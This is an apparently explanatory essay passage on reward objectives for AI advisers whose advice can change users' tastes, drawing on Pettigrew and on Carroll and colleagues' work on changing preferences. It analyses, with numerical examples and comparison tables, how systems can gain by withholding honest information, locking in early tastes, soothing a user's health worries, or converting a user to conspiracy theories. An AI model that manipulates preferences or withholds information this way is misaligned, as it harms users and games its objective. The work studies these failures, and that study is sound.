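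If both numbers in the last column are halved, the student still prefers the laboratory job and would make the same choice as before between any two gambles. But the first adviser now gets only 3.5 by steering, so it discloses instead. This adviser's behavior therefore depends on how strong the later tastes are relative to the earlier ones, and no one can infer that from the student's choices.

An economist can measure how much someone values an outcome by finding the gamble between their best and worst outcomes that they consider equally good. This fixes every value except those of the best and worst outcomes, which the economist can set at will. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) compares combining numbers from before and after a change of tastes, without matching the scales, to averaging Celsius with Fahrenheit.

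One way to match them is the *zero-one rule*, which sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Medical school is then worth 0.6 by the student's earlier tastes, and the laboratory job is worth 1 by the later ones, so the first adviser steers whatever the original scale. But suppose the student hears of a research post that is worth 14 by the later tastes and less than 10 by the earlier ones. The laboratory job falls to 0.5, below medical school's 0.6, and the adviser stops steering, even though nobody is offering the student the research post. Pettigrew rejects the rule on similar grounds, because under it someone who imagines ever more horrible tortures would come to value a lemon ice cream more.

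Another method is to have people imagine being their selves before and after the change, and compare the two. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this when the change is large. But he thinks the strength of a desire is real, since it affects how disappointed people are when they miss out as well as what they choose. He also thinks a related method can put the two selves' desires on a common scale. Until someone can apply such a method to an assistant's users, a developer has mainly their choices and ratings to go on. Ratings don't solve the problem, because four stars may mean something different after a user's tastes change.

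### Paying by the tastes the person started with

The obvious way to keep an adviser from steering a person's wants is to judge every result by the person's original tastes. The adviser then gains nothing by making the person easier to please, and nobody has to compare satisfaction under the old tastes with satisfaction under the new ones.

Judging advice by a person's original tastes is meant to prevent manipulation, but it gives the adviser a new reason to withhold information that would change those tastes. Suppose an honest account of a surgeon's life would change a student's tastes, so that the student came to prefer laboratory work to surgery. By the student's original tastes, giving the account is worth 4 and withholding it is worth 6, so the adviser withholds it.

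Carroll and colleagues call this effect *reward lock-in*. They describe a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions by doing it. A robot partner rewarded according to the player's original tastes has a reason to block access to the onions, even when using them would raise the score. Similarly, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user approved of at first but would have come to question. Asking for the user's views again from time to time may not help, because the user will repeat the views the chatbot has preserved.

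This objective can also reward changing a person's tastes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An adviser rewarded according to his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although each period as a poet is worth −10 to him by his new tastes.

The person may also be unable to judge the new life in advance. Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, imagines someone whose friends have become vampires and recommend it, but who can't learn what it is like without becoming one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* calls an experience transformative only if it changes a person both *epistemically*, by teaching them something they could learn no other way, and *personally*, by changing what matters to them. The epistemic change alone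 resembles discovering a taste for skiing. When both changes happen, any estimate of how good the new life is by the person's original tastes is partly a guess.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that cases where an experience following a choice transforms someone pose no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. Even if Chang is right, an adviser's contract would have to specify whose tastes determine the pay.

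### Paying by the tastes the person ends up with

The case for judging advice by the person's later tastes is that they will have those tastes when living with the result, and will know more about it by then. Rating advice in hindsight uses the later tastes, and it greatly improved the shopping advice described earlier. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same *adaptive preference*, one formed to fit the options a person has, can be bad for them from the perspective of one time in their life and unobjectionable from another. By this argument, a student who is glad to have ended up in the laboratory need not be making a mistake.

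An adviser can shape the tastes that will determine its reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. They argue that ordinary training on human ratings is similar because evaluators judge an answer after it has affected them.

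Governments face the same problem with *nudges*, which influence people's choices by changing how the options are presented. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein objected that a nudge can pass this test by changing people's values, as *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) recounts. Someone who would rather stay childless might adopt a child after a nudge, come to love the child and be glad of the nudge. Pettigrew considers it wrong to approve the nudge because the person is glad of it afterwards.

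An objective could instead reward the adviser in each period by the tastes the person has in that period. Extending this reward over a longer time helped the person who had yet to discover skiing, but it can make things worse when advice can change tastes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first time is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later time is worth 100. Leaving him alone is worth 10 each time. Over two rounds, leaving him alone earns the system more (20 against 0), but over three, converting him does (100 against 30).

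Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for changes that are certain and irreversible. If the new tastes allow a higher long-run average reward, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough period. Counting only the next round's reward isn't safe either, because the system would choose clickbait, which pleases users at once but makes them distrust its recommendations later.

### Giving weight to both

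One compromise gives weight *w* to the earlier tastes and 1 − *w* to the later ones. Disclosure is still worth 6, because it leaves the student's tastes unchanged. Steering is worth 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 3*w*, so the adviser steers if *w* is below 1/3. Doubling the scale of the later tastes raises that threshold to 4/5. Choosing fair weights therefore achieves little unless there is also a way to match the two scales.

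Pettigrew argues that people should make their own decisions by taking a weighted sum of the values their past, present and future selves give each option, because each person decides on behalf of all these selves, much as a state decides for its citizens. In his main example, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation, which are worth 3 and 5 to her now. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and police work will then be worth 10 to her. Leaving aside her past selves, she should join if her present self has less than 5/7 of the weight.

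The weights are partly up to her. In Pettigrew's view, people usually owe some weight to each of their selves, but not to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to the future self the decision will affect most. Beyond that, they are free to favour the selves they recognise themselves in.

He uses the same sums to test nudges. Suppose that, before adopting, someone values a childless life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. After adopting, they value a childless life at 4 and life as a parent at 128. If the present self has three quarters of the weight, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38 before the adoption, compared with 12 for a childless life. If the person gives the new self more weight than the old one after adopting, the sum then also favours parenthood, so the nudge is legitimate. Dividing both post-adoption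 values by 16 would change none of the parent's choices, but parenthood would then be worth only 8 in the first sum, and the nudge would fail the test.

Some people may already choose their own tastes in this way. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called *mindset flexibility* determines how much weight they give to the worldview they expect to have, compared with their current one. In one of the paper's problems, the current worldview has a weight of λ and the new one 1 − λ. With these weights, the student would choose to acquire a taste for laboratory work if λ were below 1/3, the same threshold as the adviser's.

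An adviser could therefore use the student's own weights, and would then steer only students who would have chosen the change themselves. Pettigrew suggests estimating these weights from what people say and how they have chosen in the past, but acknowledges that many people have never settled on weights, even for a decision as common as how much to pay into a pension. An adviser able to change someone's tastes might also be able to change their weights. Carroll and colleagues add that resetting the weights at every decision can lead to inconsistent plans.

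### Requiring approval

Another option is to allow a change only if the person would approve of it both before and after. The student would reject steering beforehand, since it replaces something worth 6 with something worth 4. This test doesn't require a common scale for the person's values before and after the change, because each judgment compares the two options using only the values the person holds at that time.

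But someone can approve of a choice both before and after making it and still end up worse off. Pettigrew describes a person who values parenthood at 128 and a childless life at 120, but who after adopting would value them at 12 and 8. This person prefers parenthood at both times, yet by adopting ends up with a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they valued at 120. The approval test misses this loss because it never compares the two selves. A weighted sum with three quarters of the weight on the present self does count the loss, giving parenthood 99 and a childless life, which leaves the person's values unchanged, 120.

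Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, *unambiguous desirability*. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which any alternative that is better by some tastes is worse by others. Suppose a student who hears nothing from the adviser applies to medical school anyway, with a 0.5 chance of qualifying. Disclosure helps the student prepare, which raises the value of applying from 5 to 6 by the earlier tastes and from 2.5 to 3 by the later ones. An adviser rewarded for improvements of this kind will disclose. It gets no reward for steering, because steering lowers the result from 5 to 4 by the earlier tastes.

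The rule can also block honest advice. Suppose a student who hears nothing underestimates the chance of qualifying and takes the laboratory job. Disclosure would send this student to medical school, which would raise the result from 4 to 6 by the earlier tastes but lower it from 7 to 3 by the later ones. Disclosure therefore fails the test because of tastes the student would acquire only if the adviser manipulated them. A developer could leave those tastes out of the test, but would then have to decide which changes of taste are legitimate.

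A flat fee avoids all these comparisons, but it leaves the adviser indifferent about what to tell the student. A small commission from the laboratory or the effort of a long conversation would then determine what the adviser says.

The table shows how an adviser behaves under each objective when the laboratory job is worth 3.5, 7 or 14, judged by the student's later tastes. It assumes that a student who hears nothing applies to medical school.

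| What determines the adviser's pay | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tastes | Discloses | Discloses | Discloses |
| Later tastes | Discloses | Steers | Steers |
| Equal weights | Discloses | Discloses | Steers |
| Approval before and after | Discloses | Discloses | Discloses |
| Improvements by every set of tastes | Discloses | Discloses | Discloses |
| Flat fee | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |

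### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues developed their examples within a general model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, and used it to compare eight objectives. At each step in the model, the AI system acts, and its action can change both the world and how the person evaluates it. The table below shows which action is best under each objective for Bob, Derek and Diana. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she would want nudges once she had more energy.

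| Objective | Show Bob conspiracy theories? | Nudge Diana? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes in each period | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final tastes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Initial tastes | No | No | Yes |
| Tastes the person would have had without the system | No | No | Yes |
| Tastes in each period, with no influence on tastes allowed | No | No | No |
| Next step only | No | No | Yes |
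| One chosen set of tastes | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | No | No | No |

Bob's and Diana's columns are identical because their examples have the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone might reasonably want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only these numbers cannot treat Bob and Diana differently, so the objective would need further information, such as how the change comes about or which tastes deserve more respect.

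Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are so cautious that the system is often not allowed to do anything. Developers therefore have to make value judgements or accept less useful systems. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

Later work has looked for the missing information in what caused the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose answers to moral questions shift over time. An AI system should perhaps keep to their earlier answers if they have started to ignore some of the facts, but it should follow the later ones if they have been working out what they think. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that an objective based only on satisfying the preferences people express can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one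 that shapes what they come to want. It suggests adapting models from economics, political science and decision theory that already allow for changing preferences.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to whole populations, whose values also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI alignment shouldn't treat preferences as basic, which all these proposals do.

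The original theorem holds again if the adviser is rewarded according to the tastes the person would have after hearing everything the adviser knows. Under full disclosure, the person has exactly those tastes and chooses the best action by them, so no other policy can give the adviser a higher reward in any state. This adviser doesn't steer the student towards the laboratory, and it gives the honest account of a surgeon's life even if that changes the student's mind.

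This objective is difficult to apply, though. Two equally complete accounts that differ in order or tone may leave the student with different tastes. If the adviser withholds something, nobody can observe what tastes the student would have had after a complete account.

### Forecasting satisfaction

A client might try to avoid these problems by paying the adviser only for forecasting the client's satisfaction accurately. Suppose the student will be satisfied with medical school only if they qualify, which has a probability of 0.6. Under the quadratic rule, an adviser who honestly forecasts a probability of *p* earns 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.76 here. If the adviser steers the student into the laboratory job, where the chance of satisfaction is 0.95, an honest forecast earns about 0.95. The adviser therefore earns more by steering the student, even though it forecasts honestly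 in both cases.

The rule rewards the adviser for making the student's tastes predictable, whether or not the student ends up happy. If the adviser could make the student certain to be dissatisfied with any career, a forecast of 0 would earn the full score of 1. The same problem arises when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, because the adviser scores better when the outcome is easier to predict.

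Adding a reward for satisfaction removes the adviser's incentive to make the student miserable. The rule that gives 2*r* − *r*² for a success and −*r*² for a failure earns an honest adviser *p*² on average, which is 0.36 for medical school and about 0.90 for the laboratory. But it still favours tastes that are easy to satisfy, as does rewarding the adviser by the student's later tastes.

If the forecaster were scored in a zero-sum game against a second forecaster who hears what the student has heard, it would gain nothing by steering the student. But neither forecaster would have a reason to tell the student more.

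A developer can also create this incentive by accident. Carroll and colleagues describe recommender systems that predict a long-term measure, such as how long a user will keep watching, and show the item with the best prediction. YouTube worked this way in 2016. Although such a system picks one video at a time, its prediction includes that video's effect on what the user will want afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if the developer keeps retraining the system on its own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up choosing as if it had planned the whole sequence.
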